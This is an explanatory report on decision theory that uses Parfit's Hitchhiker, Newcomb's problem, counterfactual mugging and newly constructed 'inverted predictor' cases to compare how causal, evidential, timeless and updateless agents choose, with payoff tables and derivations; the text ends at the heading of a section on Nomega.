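# Inverted predictors as counterexamples to timeless and updateless decision theory

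## What is Parfit's Hitchhiker, and why do timeless and updateless agents pay?

Parfit's Hitchhiker is a thought experiment that philosophers and computer scientists use to compare decision theories, which are rules for how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. A traveller stranded in the desert needs a lift from a driver who can tell whether a promise to pay is sincere and helps only people who will pay afterwards. Once the traveller reaches town, paying brings no further benefit. A selfish traveller who follows causal or evidential decision theory, the two standard academic rules, would therefore keep the money, so the driver leaves them in the desert. A traveller who follows either of two newer rules, timeless and updateless decision theory, would pay, and so gets the lift and survives. Defenders of the newer rules count this heavily in their favour, though a driver with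 different preferences might have rewarded a different kind of traveller.

### Two versions of the story

Parfit (1984) told the story in the first person in *Reasons and Persons*. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver. He cannot pay on the spot, so he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. But he is "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not do it. The driver can see this, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. Nobody in this version of the story is dying.

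Parfit thought the traveller could not get home by simply deciding, there and then, to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can form the decision, he must believe that he will later act against his own interest, and if he would believe this only when it was true, then he was not "never self-denying" in the first place. He therefore loses the lift because of a disposition, which is what an agent would do if a given situation arose, whether or not it arises. This traveller would withhold the reward if he were driven home, though he never gets the chance. Parfit wanted the case to show that someone who never does anything worse for himself can still fare worse than a trustworthy person. He did not offer it as proof that the act of paying is rational, which is a separate dispute.

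Most later writers use the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker* (2016), the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying tiny involuntary facial movements. Both are perfectly selfish and perfectly competent reasoners. Ekman doesn't want to pursue a debt in small claims court, so he asks whether the traveller can honestly say that he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine in town and hand it over. Yudkowsky acknowledges in a footnote that many readers would say they'd pay out of honesty. He asks them to set this aside, because the puzzle is whether an ideally selfish agent would survive by following whatever principle of choice those readers think is right.

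The driver is a predictor, someone who forecasts an agent's choice and sets a reward based on the forecast. (In much of the literature, the predictor is an imaginary being called Omega.) A choice point is a situation in which an agent must choose, identified by what the agent has observed. The traveller faces two choice points. In the desert she must answer the driver's question, and in town she must pay or refuse. A policy assigns an action to every choice point, for instance "say yes in the desert and pay in town". The driver can tell whether she will pay regardless of what she says, so only the second half of the policy affects her prospects. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible situations before it observes which one it is in. The traveller's prior covers both a future in which she reaches town and one in which she does not.

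### How each agent reasons

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Once in town, a CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying would leave her $1,000 poorer and refusing cannot put her back in the desert. She could work this out while still in the desert, so unless she can bind herself to pay, her promise there is a lie, and the driver detects it and leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that a binding precommitment to pay would have given her a better outcome, and CDT itself favours making one in the desert, because it would cause the driver to help.

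Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. An EDT agent refuses to pay, because by the time she chooses, she can see the town around her. Given that observation, paying is no further evidence about her survival and only means that she loses $1,000. In the desert she foresees that she will refuse, and she dies there too. Before she knows whether she will get the lift, learning that she is a payer would be excellent news, since most payers get it and most refusers do not. An EDT agent who had to decide at that point, and who could not reopen the decision, would therefore have chosen to pay.

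An agent following timeless decision theory (TDT) updates on what she has observed, then chooses as if fixing the output of the computation she runs, wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) extends the causal diagrams that CDT already uses by including the decision-maker as a computational process that other processes may resemble. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336. No signal passes between them, yet it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. The driver reading the traveller's face is like a second, less reliable calculator working out what she will do in town. At the cash machine, the TDT agent therefore considers what would have happened if her computation had output "refuse". The driver would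 very probably have predicted refusal and left her to die. So she pays, and because she can foresee this in the desert, her "yes" to the driver is truthful.

It is odd for an agent who can see the town to still count "I died in the desert" as a result of refusing. The 2009 LessWrong post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes the mechanism. The agent holds fixed the initial conditions of her computation and recalculates everything that depends on its output. That includes her physical act and the predictor's earlier act, which in the hitchhiker's case determines whether she is in town.

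Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule of choosing the policy that is best by the prior, and following it whatever one observes. It goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, who pictured the world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure at various places. The agent picks outputs by tracing how each would change the running of all the programs it cares about, and at no point does it strike out programs on the strength of what it has seen. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later form of the theory compactly. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

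EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where E ranges over the possible histories, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history if it implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). All the deliberation happens before any input, so an observation serves only to look up the answer. For the hitchhiker, the mapping that sends "I can see that I am in town" to "pay $1,000" scores best, and the arrival in town gives a UDT agent no occasion to reopen the question.

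TDT and UDT agents therefore both pay, but they differ in whether they update on what they have observed. This difference doesn't affect the hitchhiker's decision, because the town she observes is a consequence of the computation whose output she is choosing. It does affect the decision in Dai's first example, in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. The result doesn't depend on anything the agent computes, so a TDT agent treats it as settled, concludes that she can't get the $10,000, and keeps her $100. A UDT agent still gives tails its prior probability of one half. With a perfect predictor, the expected value of a policy of paying is then 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while that of refusing is zero, so she pays.

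Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later academic statement of the family to which TDT and UDT belong. Yudkowsky and Soares define an FDT agent as one who picks the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here P stands for her probabilities, G for a diagram of what depends on what, x for what she has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. The "do" marks an intervention, in which she imagines setting the output of her own decision function to a and lets everything that depends on it change to match. The observation x only selects which output she imagines setting, the one for "I see the town" or the one for some other sight. It does not remove from P the worlds in which she never reached town. So on the point where TDT and UDT differ, FDT as they write it agrees with UDT, and they mention that in their preferred version agents choose among whole policies. They also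 concede that nobody has a general method for working out G, which requires knowing what in the world would have differed if a given computation had come out otherwise. In the hitchhiker's case, the story provides the diagram.

### How good a reader of faces must the driver be?

In Parfit's version, the traveller cannot lie. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, and dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, where dollars stand for whatever the agent values. More generally, let life be worth V and death zero, let c be the price of the lift, and let p be the probability that the driver predicts correctly, whether or not the traveller is disposed to pay.

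A traveller disposed to pay gets the lift with probability p and ends with V − c. Otherwise the driver misjudges her and she dies, though she would have paid. Her expected value is p(V − c). A traveller disposed to refuse gets the lift only when the driver errs, and then she keeps everything, so her expected value is (1 − p)V. Paying is the better disposition when

p(V − c) > (1 − p)V,

which rearranges to p(2V − c) > V, and so to

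p > V / (2V − c).

With V = $1,000,000 and c = $1,000 the threshold is 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 0.50025.

| Driver's accuracy p | Disposed to pay | Disposed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.51 | $509,490 | $490,000 |
| 0.75 | $749,250 | $250,000 |
| 0.99 | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| 1.00 | $999,000 | $0 |

If the driver guesses at random, refusing is better than paying by $500 on average, half the price of the ride. Almost any skill beyond that makes the disposition to pay better, which is why Yudkowsky says that the problem needs only a driver fairly good at reading faces, not an infallible Ekman, and a traveller who would give more than $1,000 for a sizeable improvement in her odds of survival. The accuracy required rises with the price. If the driver asked for half the value of the traveller's life, he would need to be right more than two times in three before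 the disposition to pay was better.

Assuming that the driver is equally good at spotting payers and refusers only simplifies the calculation. Suppose instead that payers get the lift with probability a and refusers with probability r. Paying is then better when a(V − c) > rV, which means r/a must be below 1 − c/V, or 0.999 on the figures above. The driver therefore has to favour payers over refusers by a little more than one part in a thousand. Because the comparison depends only on the ratio r/a, it doesn't matter how often he stops overall.

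These are all *ex ante* judgements, made from the prior before the traveller knows whether the driver will take her. Judged *ex post*, the best outcome goes to a refuser whom the driver misread, because she reaches town alive and keeps her $1,000. At 99% accuracy, this happens to one refuser in a hundred. A CDT or EDT agent who finds herself in town compares $999,000 for paying with $1,000,000 for refusing. A UDT agent in the same position compares the expected values of the two policies, which are $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. Both agents calculate correctly, but they disagree about which comparison should guide the choice.

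### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

Parfit's Hitchhiker is one of a family of cases descended from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses.

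| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B ("one-boxing") | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes ("two-boxing") | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes, because doing so yields $1,000 more whatever box B holds. The predictor expected this and has nearly always left box B empty, so her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent has not seen inside box B, so her choice is still evidence about its contents. Taking only box B is evidence that it holds $1,000,000, so she does that, for an expected $990,000. TDT, UDT and FDT agents also take only box B, because they treat the prediction as a second run of their own computation.

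In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. EDT and CDT agents would both take the two full boxes, just as they both refuse to pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Once they can see that box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and their choice gives no further evidence about the contents. Because they would take both, they almost always find box B empty. An FDT agent would leave the $1,000, so she almost always finds the million in box B.

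Yudkowsky and Soares call one-boxing here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, and the payoffs support this. If an agent who finds box B empty at least takes the $1,000 from box A, the possible results are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when B is full, $1,000,000 for taking only B when it is full, and $1,000 when B is empty. Subtracting $1,000 from each gives the hitchhiker's payoffs of V, V − c and zero, with the same accuracy threshold. At 99% accuracy, the one-boxer expects $990,010 and the two-boxer $11,000. Still, many philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is due to the framing, since the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert and the box story to money in plain view. The hitchhiker who refuses to pay is also cheating someone who saved her life, whereas nobody feels they owe a predictor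 anything.

The two cases differ in how many choice points the agent might reach. The hitchhiker has only one, because if the driver abandons him he has nothing left to decide. The transparent problem has two, "full" and "empty", because an agent who sees an empty box B still has a choice to make. The predictor's rule as stated depends only on what the agent would do at "full", but it could as easily have depended on what the agent would do at "empty".

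Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how much its followers tend to get, and that agents who pay and who take one box end up with more of what they want. Others, including the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, accept the figures but draw a different conclusion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that the set-up rewards people who choose irrationally. He thinks it is rational to take both transparent boxes, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all of those who take one leave with a million.

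Yudkowsky points out that the hitchhiker's driver, unlike Omega, has an ordinary motive. He wants his $1,000, and he can expect it only from people who will pay. But the calculation that favours paying doesn't use this motive. It needs only the probabilities that he rescues payers (a) and refusers (r), and it favours paying because a is larger. If a driver preferred to rescue refusers, r would be larger and the same formula would favour refusing. This raises the question of whether paying wins because it is a good policy or only because the traveller happened to meet a driver who rewards it.

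## What happens when a driver rewards the opposite disposition?

An inverted predictor rewards the opposite disposition from an ordinary predictor. In the desert case, this is a driver who gives lifts only to travellers who would refuse to pay. He does no harm to timeless and updateless agents if he cares only how they would treat him, because they can refuse to pay him and still pay everyone else. But if he cares how they would treat an ordinary driver, a single choice decides whether they get a lift from each driver. Every policy then loses one of the two lifts, and the two theories can disagree about which one to lose.

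The cases below keep the earlier values of V = $1,000,000 for the traveller's life, zero for death and c = $1,000 for the fare. The drivers predict perfectly unless another accuracy is stated, and the traveller knows their rules. The cases with two rival drivers are original to this report.

### A driver who rescues only refusers

Suppose only one driver uses the road, and he rescues the traveller only if she would refuse to give him $1,000 once they reached town. He forecasts what she would do if he drove her, so the question has a definite answer even when he leaves her behind.

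| Disposition towards this driver | What he does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Leaves her | $0 |
| Refuse | Rescues her | $1,000,000 |

A TDT agent who finds herself in town considers what would have happened if her computation had output "pay". The driver would have foreseen this and left her behind, so she values paying at $0 and refusing at $1,000,000. A UDT agent compares the same two figures before anything happens. CDT and EDT agents also refuse, for the simpler reason that they are already in town and would rather keep the money. All four survive, and each ends up $1,000 richer than a traveller who paid an ordinary driver. Refusing is better even if the inverted driver predicts no better than chance. If he is right with probability p, a refuser expects pV and a payer expects (1 − p)(V − c), where V is the $1,000,000 value of rescue and c is the $1,000 payment. At p = 0.5, the refuser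 expects $500,000 and the payer $499,500.

Refusing to pay the inverted driver does not reduce the traveller's chance of a ride from an ordinary driver. Arriving in town with one driver is a different choice point from arriving with the other, so a policy can assign a different act to each.

| Policy | Ordinary driver comes | Inverted driver comes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay both | $999,000 | $0 |
| Pay the ordinary driver, refuse the inverted one | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
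| Refuse the ordinary driver, pay the inverted one | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $1,000,000 |

TDT and UDT agents pay the ordinary driver and refuse the inverted one, which is the best policy whichever driver turns up. CDT and EDT agents refuse both. Inverted drivers are a problem for the traveller who pays her debts out of fixed habit, like the trustworthy person in Parfit's comparison. She would pay both drivers, so the inverted one would leave her in the desert.

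Philosophers who defend two-boxing have faced a related difficulty. They say that Newcomb's predictor happens to reward one-boxers, and they would like to find an equally possible set-up that makes two-boxers rich. In the blog post *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz admits that such a set-up is hard to find and reports that David Lewis conjectured that nobody could build one. A predictor who openly filled box B for two-boxers would not work, because EDT agents would then take both boxes too.

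Schwarz's own attempt pays the reward a day after the choice. A pensioner who cares only about today's spending money faces a small Newcomb problem every morning, with $10 in the transparent box and $100 in the opaque one if a psychologist has predicted one-boxing. He also receives a pension of $1,000 if he took both boxes the day before, and $100 if he took one. He already has today's pension when he chooses, and he doesn't care about tomorrow's. An EDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box and has $200 to spend on most days. A CDT agent takes both boxes and has $1,010. Schwarz says only that the story "seems to come close" to what Lewis thought impossible. An agent who chose one policy for all days would avoid the problem, since always taking both boxes yields more money. But the story does separate the reward from the choice the agent thinks she is making, and a second driver in the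 desert can do the same.

### A rival who rewards paying Ann

Suppose an ordinary driver, Ann, rescues travellers who would pay her. Her rival Bob charges nothing, but he rescues only travellers who would pay Ann after she gave them a ride. Exactly one of the two drivers will pass, Ann with probability q and Bob with probability 1 − q.

| Disposition after a ride from Ann | Ann comes | Bob comes | Expected value |
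|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Ann | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | V − qc |
| Refuse Ann | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Bob decides whether to give the traveller a lift based on what she would do at a choice point she never reaches if he comes. But he wants the same act there that Ann wants, so the same disposition gets her a lift from either driver. If the two drivers are equally likely, a UDT agent compares an expected $999,500 with nothing and pays Ann. A TDT agent also pays. After Ann has driven her to town, she reasons that Ann would have left her to die if her computation had output "refuse". She doesn't need to think about Bob, and if he comes instead, he can see that she would have paid Ann and takes her to town. CDT and EDT agents would refuse to pay Ann, so neither driver takes them.

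The two theories agree here only because Ann is a predictor too. Suppose instead that Ann rescues everyone without reading their faces but still asks for $1,000 in town, while Bob keeps his rule. Under the prior, paying Ann is now worth V − qc and refusing her is worth qV, because a refuser loses only Bob's lift. A UDT agent pays as long as q is below V/(V + c), or about 0.999. A TDT agent who has learned that Ann drove her sees no benefit in paying, because Ann would have rescued her anyway and Bob did not come. She keeps her $1,000, and Bob, foreseeing this, would have left her in the desert. If the drivers are equally likely, the TDT agent's disposition is worth $500,000 and the UDT agent's is worth $999,500. The case has the same structure as Dai's coin toss, with Ann as heads and Bob as tails.

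### A rival who rewards refusing Ann

Now suppose Ann reads faces again and Bob is inverted. Bob still charges nothing, but he rescues only travellers who would *refuse* to pay Ann after getting a ride from her.

| Disposition after a ride from Ann | Ann comes | Bob comes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Ann | $999,000 | $0 | q(V − c) |
| Refuse Ann | $0 | $1,000,000 | (1 − q)V |

No policy gets the traveller both lifts, because a policy assigns one act to "in town after a ride from Ann", and whichever act it assigns, one of the drivers leaves. The traveller could plan to toss a coin in town. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, counts such a plan as one more act that a deterministic decision procedure can output. But if the drivers can foresee how the coin will land, tossing it gives her a weighted average of the two expected values in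 the table, which cannot exceed the larger of them.

The best policy therefore depends on how likely each driver is.

| Chance q that Ann comes | Pay Ann | Refuse Ann |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $99,900 | $900,000 |
| 0.5 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.9 | $899,100 | $100,000 |

A UDT agent chooses her policy from this table. When q is 0.1, her policy is to refuse to pay Ann, and she keeps to it even if Ann appears. Ann, who predicts perfectly, then reads her face and drives off, so the traveller dies without ever getting the chance to refuse. In the other nine cases out of ten, Bob appears and she survives. When q is 0.9, she pays. An FDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares define one, does the same, because the formula does not update her prior over the drivers on what she has seen.

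A TDT agent pays Ann at both values of q. The agent is in town and knows that Ann drove her. She holds fixed which driver came, because that did not depend on anything she computes. She recalculates Ann's decision to stop, because Ann made it by forecasting the output of the agent's computation. If the output is "pay", Ann takes her to town and the agent ends with $999,000; if it is "refuse", Ann leaves her and she ends with nothing. Bob's rule does not affect this calculation, since Bob did not come. But Bob would have seen in her face that she would pay, and left her, so at q = 0.1 her disposition is worth $99,900 by the prior, a ninth of what the UDT agent expects. If Ann came only once in a thousand times, the TDT agent would still pay, and would expect $999 where the UDT agent expects $999,000.

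We can check this result against the timeless procedure as Yudkowsky described it in 2010, in which the agent returns whichever output of her computation gives the world the highest expected utility. Here the computation determines what she does in town after a ride from Ann, and it appears both in her own head and in the driver's forecast. The expected utilities also depend on the probability that Ann was the driver. If she uses the probability she has after looking at Ann, which is one, they are $999,000 for paying and zero for refusing. If she uses her prior of 0.1, they are $99,900 for paying and $900,000 for refusing, so she refuses.

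The procedure in the 2010 paper therefore gives either answer, depending on which probability she uses. Yudkowsky described it only in words and put off the formal algorithm because he wanted to add further steps. On the usual account of TDT, its agents update first, and it follows that they pay Ann. Yudkowsky's later article on Parfit's Hitchhiker supports this account. In it he describes how a timeless agent reasons "even without the updateless feature", which treats that feature as an addition.

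*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that agents who choose policies outperform agents who condition on their observations, wherever the two differ. An agent who chooses policies can always choose to act on everything she has observed, but an agent who conditions on her observations cannot always imitate the best policy. This holds for the traveller, since the UDT agent does exactly what the TDT agent does at q = 0.9, and at q = 0.1 she has a better option that the TDT agent cannot follow through on. But the advantage is only *ex ante*. In the world where Ann comes, the TDT agent lives and the UDT agent dies, and someone who thinks a choice should serve the actual world will not be persuaded by an average that includes the world where Bob comes.

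The nearest published relative of this case is a forum post, *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* (2019), written in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. In its "Inverse Newcomb's Problem", the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes in the *standard* Newcomb's problem. An agent facing the inverse problem does best to take both boxes in front of her, whatever she would do in the standard one, because her act there has no bearing on the forecast. The post then gives each agent both problems and adds up the winnings, ignoring the predictor's rare errors:

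| Agent | Standard problem | Inverse problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT, one-boxing in the standard problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| CDT, two-boxing in the standard problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

The CDT agent is $1,000 ahead over two problems, or $500 per problem. When the two drivers are equally likely, refusing to pay Ann also beats paying her by $500. In both cases the two large prizes cancel out, so the difference comes only from the small sum.

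The FDT agent in the post chooses in the standard problem as though the inverse one did not exist. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* objected that if someone explained the inverse problem to the agent, and she knew she had to win it, she would take both boxes in the standard problem. The totals support this objection. An agent who knew she would face each problem once, and who chose her policy by the prior, would compare $1,001,000 with $1,002,000 and take both boxes, as the CDT agent does. The example therefore counts against an agent who has left the second predictor out of her model, or who, like the TDT agent with Ann, has stopped counting the predictor she did not meet.

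The post also claims that neither predictor is more likely than the other, since that depends on what the imaginary predictor wants. This is easier to accept for Omega than for drivers. Ann has an ordinary reason to favour payers, while Bob would have to be spiteful towards Ann or just odd. A traveller on a real road should probably put q well above one half, in which case a UDT agent pays Ann as usual. The case shows that the updateless answer varies with the mix of drivers, whether or not drivers like Bob are common.

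### A driver the traveller cannot identify

In all the cases so far, the traveller could see who had driven her. Suppose instead that she faints in the desert and wakes in town beside an unsigned note asking her to leave $1,000 for whoever brought her. Ann comes by with probability q and Bob with probability 1 − q. Ann rescues only travellers who would pay on finding the note, while Bob rescues only those who would ignore it.

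| Disposition on finding the note | Ann came | Bob came | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,000 | $0 | q(V − c) |
| Refuse | $0 | $1,000,000 | (1 − q)V |

These are the same figures as when Bob rewarded refusing Ann, and a UDT agent makes the same choice. They also match the earlier figures for a single driver of accuracy p, with q in place of p. If a perfect ordinary driver comes one time in ten and a perfect inverted driver comes the rest of the time, the traveller has the same chances as with a single driver who is right one time in ten. That single driver reads faces very well but acts on the reverse of what he sees.

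The equivalence also holds for a traveller who pays only some of the time. If she pays with probability x, Ann rescues her with probability x and Bob with probability 1 − x, so her chance of a lift is

qx + (1 − q)(1 − x).

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tests learning agents on Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, uses a formula that reduces to this one. A predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability x(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α), where x is the agent's probability of one-boxing. This formula describes a perfect predictor mixed with a random guesser, but it can be rewritten as αx + (1 − α)(1 − x), which describes a perfect predictor mixed with an inverted one.

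*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin. On tails he simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads he decides at random whether to fill the box. The random choice is right half the time, so his accuracy is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A mixture of ordinary predictors (three in four) and inverted ones (one in four) would be equally accurate. In either case, one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Mixing in random guesses can never bring accuracy below one half, so accuracy lower than that requires some inverted predictors.

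For a UDT agent, the way the forecasts come about makes no difference as long as the chances are the same. For a TDT agent it does matter, because she tries to work out who drove her. She has woken in town, so somebody rescued her, and this is evidence about the driver. What it is evidence *for* depends on what she thinks she is going to do. Let x now be her credence that she pays. Ann would have rescued her with probability x and Bob with probability 1 − x, so by Bayes' theorem her probability that the driver was Ann is

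r = qx / (qx + (1 − q)(1 − x)).

She then holds these odds about the driver's identity fixed and recalculates the rest. If her output is "pay", she was rescued only if the driver was Ann, so the expected value of paying is r(V − c). If her output is "refuse", she was rescued only if the driver was Bob, so the expected value of refusing is (1 − r)V. The results for q = 0.1 are as follows.

| Credence x that she pays | Probability r that Ann drove | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
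|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | $1,120 | $998,879 |
| 0.50 | 0.100 | $99,900 | $900,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.500 | $499,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.679 | $677,893 | $321,429 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | $915,750 | $83,333 |

An agent who starts out thinking that she will probably refuse concludes that Bob probably drove her, and that refusing is best. An agent who starts out nearly certain that she will pay concludes that Ann probably drove her, and that paying is best. Each conclusion strengthens the guess she began with. The tipping point is

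x* = (1 − q)V / ((1 − q)V + q(V − c)),

which is about 0.9001 when q is 0.1. At x = 0.5 her two guesses about herself cancel out, r equals q, and she reaches the same answer as the UDT agent.

Neither agent is mistaken about the facts. A payer who wakes in town is right to think that Ann brought her, because Bob would have left her behind. A refuser is right to think that Bob brought her. Yet at q = 0.1 the payer's policy is worth $99,900 and the refuser's $900,000, and the payer can't learn anything in town that would show her that her policy is worse. A TDT agent can also refuse when paying is the better policy. At q = 0.9 the tipping point falls to about 0.10, so a TDT agent whose initial credence that she pays is below that will refuse. Refusing is then worth $100,000, while paying would have been worth $899,100.

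Yudkowsky allows an agent to have a credence about her own choice while she is still making it. A timeless agent may be able to guess her decision, but she does not know it as a logical fact as long as there is the slightest chance that further thinking would change it. His paper handles doubts about the predictor with a "gating variable" in the agent's diagram. This variable selects among the computations the predictor might be running, and the agent weighs them by their probabilities. In his example the box is still closed, so the agent has seen nothing that depends on her own output, and the weights do not change. The traveller with the note has seen that she is alive in town, which does depend on her output, so her weights shift with her credence about her own choice.

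A TDT agent could escape the trap by drawing no conclusion about the driver from her rescue, on the grounds that the rescue depends on the output she is still choosing. Her probability that Ann drove would then stay at q, and she would choose as a UDT agent does. This is a partial move towards updatelessness, and the 2010 paper does not settle whether TDT allows it. Yudkowsky planned to add further steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's proposal that an agent should choose only "ratifiable" options, meaning those that still look best once she is sure she will take them. Ratifiability would not help here, because both paying and refusing are ratifiable.

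Another possible solution comes from Cooper and colleagues, who ask whether a CDT agent can arrive at the policy that is best *ex ante* by allowing that she might be a simulation run by the predictor. They prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent can always endorse the best policy, though she may be able to endorse others too. For the traveller, this means that waking beside the note no longer proves that anyone rescued her, since she would have the same experience in a driver's simulation.

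Suppose a traveller at q = 0.1 is practically certain that she will pay. By their method, she weights each situation by its expected frequency, which gives odds of 1 to 9 to 1 for being in Ann's simulation, in Bob's simulation and actually in town. Paying secures a lift worth $999,000 in Ann's simulation, forfeits one worth the same in Bob's, and costs $1,000 in town. On average, paying leaves her about $727,000 worse off, so she changes her mind and refuses. Her confidence that she would pay is no longer self-sustaining, because she has stopped taking her rescue for granted.

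### Separate and shared choice points

In these cases, several predictors each reward one particular act at one particular choice point. If the choice points are all different, a policy can win every reward by assigning to each choice point the act rewarded there. A policy can also win every reward if two predictors reward the same act at the same choice point, as when Bob rewards paying Ann. But if two predictors reward different acts at the same choice point, no policy can win both rewards. The best policy then assigns the act with the larger expected reward, calculated by multiplying the value of each reward for that act by the prior probability of meeting the predictor who offers it, and adding the results.

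Predictors can share a choice point in two ways. One predictor may base his reward on what the agent would do in another situation, as Bob does when he asks how the traveller would treat Ann. Or the agent may be unable to tell two situations apart, as with the unsigned note. A traveller who can pay an ordinary driver and refuse an inverted one can no longer do so if the inverted driver turns up in the ordinary driver's car and clothes.

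There is some dispute about when two choice points are separate, at least for an agent who reasons about the output of her own computation. In *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, a perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 however it lands. He pays her $10,000 if he predicted that she would have paid had it landed the *other* way. An agent who would pay on both results ends with $9,900 either way, and one who would refuse on both gets nothing. The post argues that the agent's choice on heads is not logically tied to her choice on tails, so only an agent who evaluates whole policies has a reason to pay.

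One commenter disagreed, arguing that the result of the coin is a detail like the colour of the walls, and that an agent running the same computation in both situations should expect the same output from it. On his view, she can pay because her choice now settles what the predictor foresaw, without evaluating whole policies. The post's author conceded the point and proposed asking for $200 on tails, so that an agent could reasonably choose differently on the two results. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, a new version the author published in 2026, makes the order of events explicit by having the predictor write down his forecast before he speaks to the agent. The agent now stands to lose $1, or $1 million in damage if the predictor foresaw a refusal on the other result.

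A UDT agent can ignore this dispute because she compares complete policies and pays on both results either way. It matters to a TDT agent because the link between her two choices determines what she counts as a consequence of the present one. The link causes her no trouble when she meets the ordinary driver or the driver who rescues only refusers. Their rules differ and are among the inputs to her computation, so the same computation can output "pay" for one and "refuse" for the other.

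## Can a predictor the agent never meets reverse an updateless choice?

An inverted predictor can change what an updateless agent does even if she never meets it, as long as her prior gives it enough weight. The best-known example adds an inverted predictor called Nomega to the coin-toss problem that Dai used to introduce UDT. A UDT agent whose prior makes Omega and Nomega equally likely refuses to pay Omega. This is awkward for UDT, because paying Omega is supposed to set it apart from theories that update. UDT's defenders have several replies, most of which depend on what they allow into the prior.

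### Counterfactual mugging

Decision theorists call the coin-toss problem counterfactual mugging. The usual version, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), swaps the sides of Dai's coin. Omega, known to be perfectly honest, asks the agent for the $100 after tails. After heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never see Omega again, so she cannot be building a reputation. She hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract that would fine her $1,000 for refusing. The coin is also deterministic. Even if the world branches, the coin lands tails in nearly every branch, so she can't assume that a copy of her is collecting the $10,000 in another one.

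As in Dai's version, a UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 under her prior. CDT and EDT agents update on the tails result and refuse. On the usual account a TDT agent refuses too, but an answer to the forum question *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* calls TDT underspecified, and reports that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay while others were sceptical.

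Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggest that one way to make paying seem natural is for the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads and that Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I foresaw that you would refuse." She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. A sceptic replies that the coin has already landed, so being that sort of person can now only cost her money.

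The other commenter describes a lottery with a $10,000 prize and two tickets left at $100 each. You are out when the seller calls, so a neighbour buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Several people feel they would owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will go on living next door to him, and nothing in the story suggests he would have kept the prize from someone unwilling to repay him. Nesov removes both features, and the feeling of debt is then much weaker.

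### Adding Nomega

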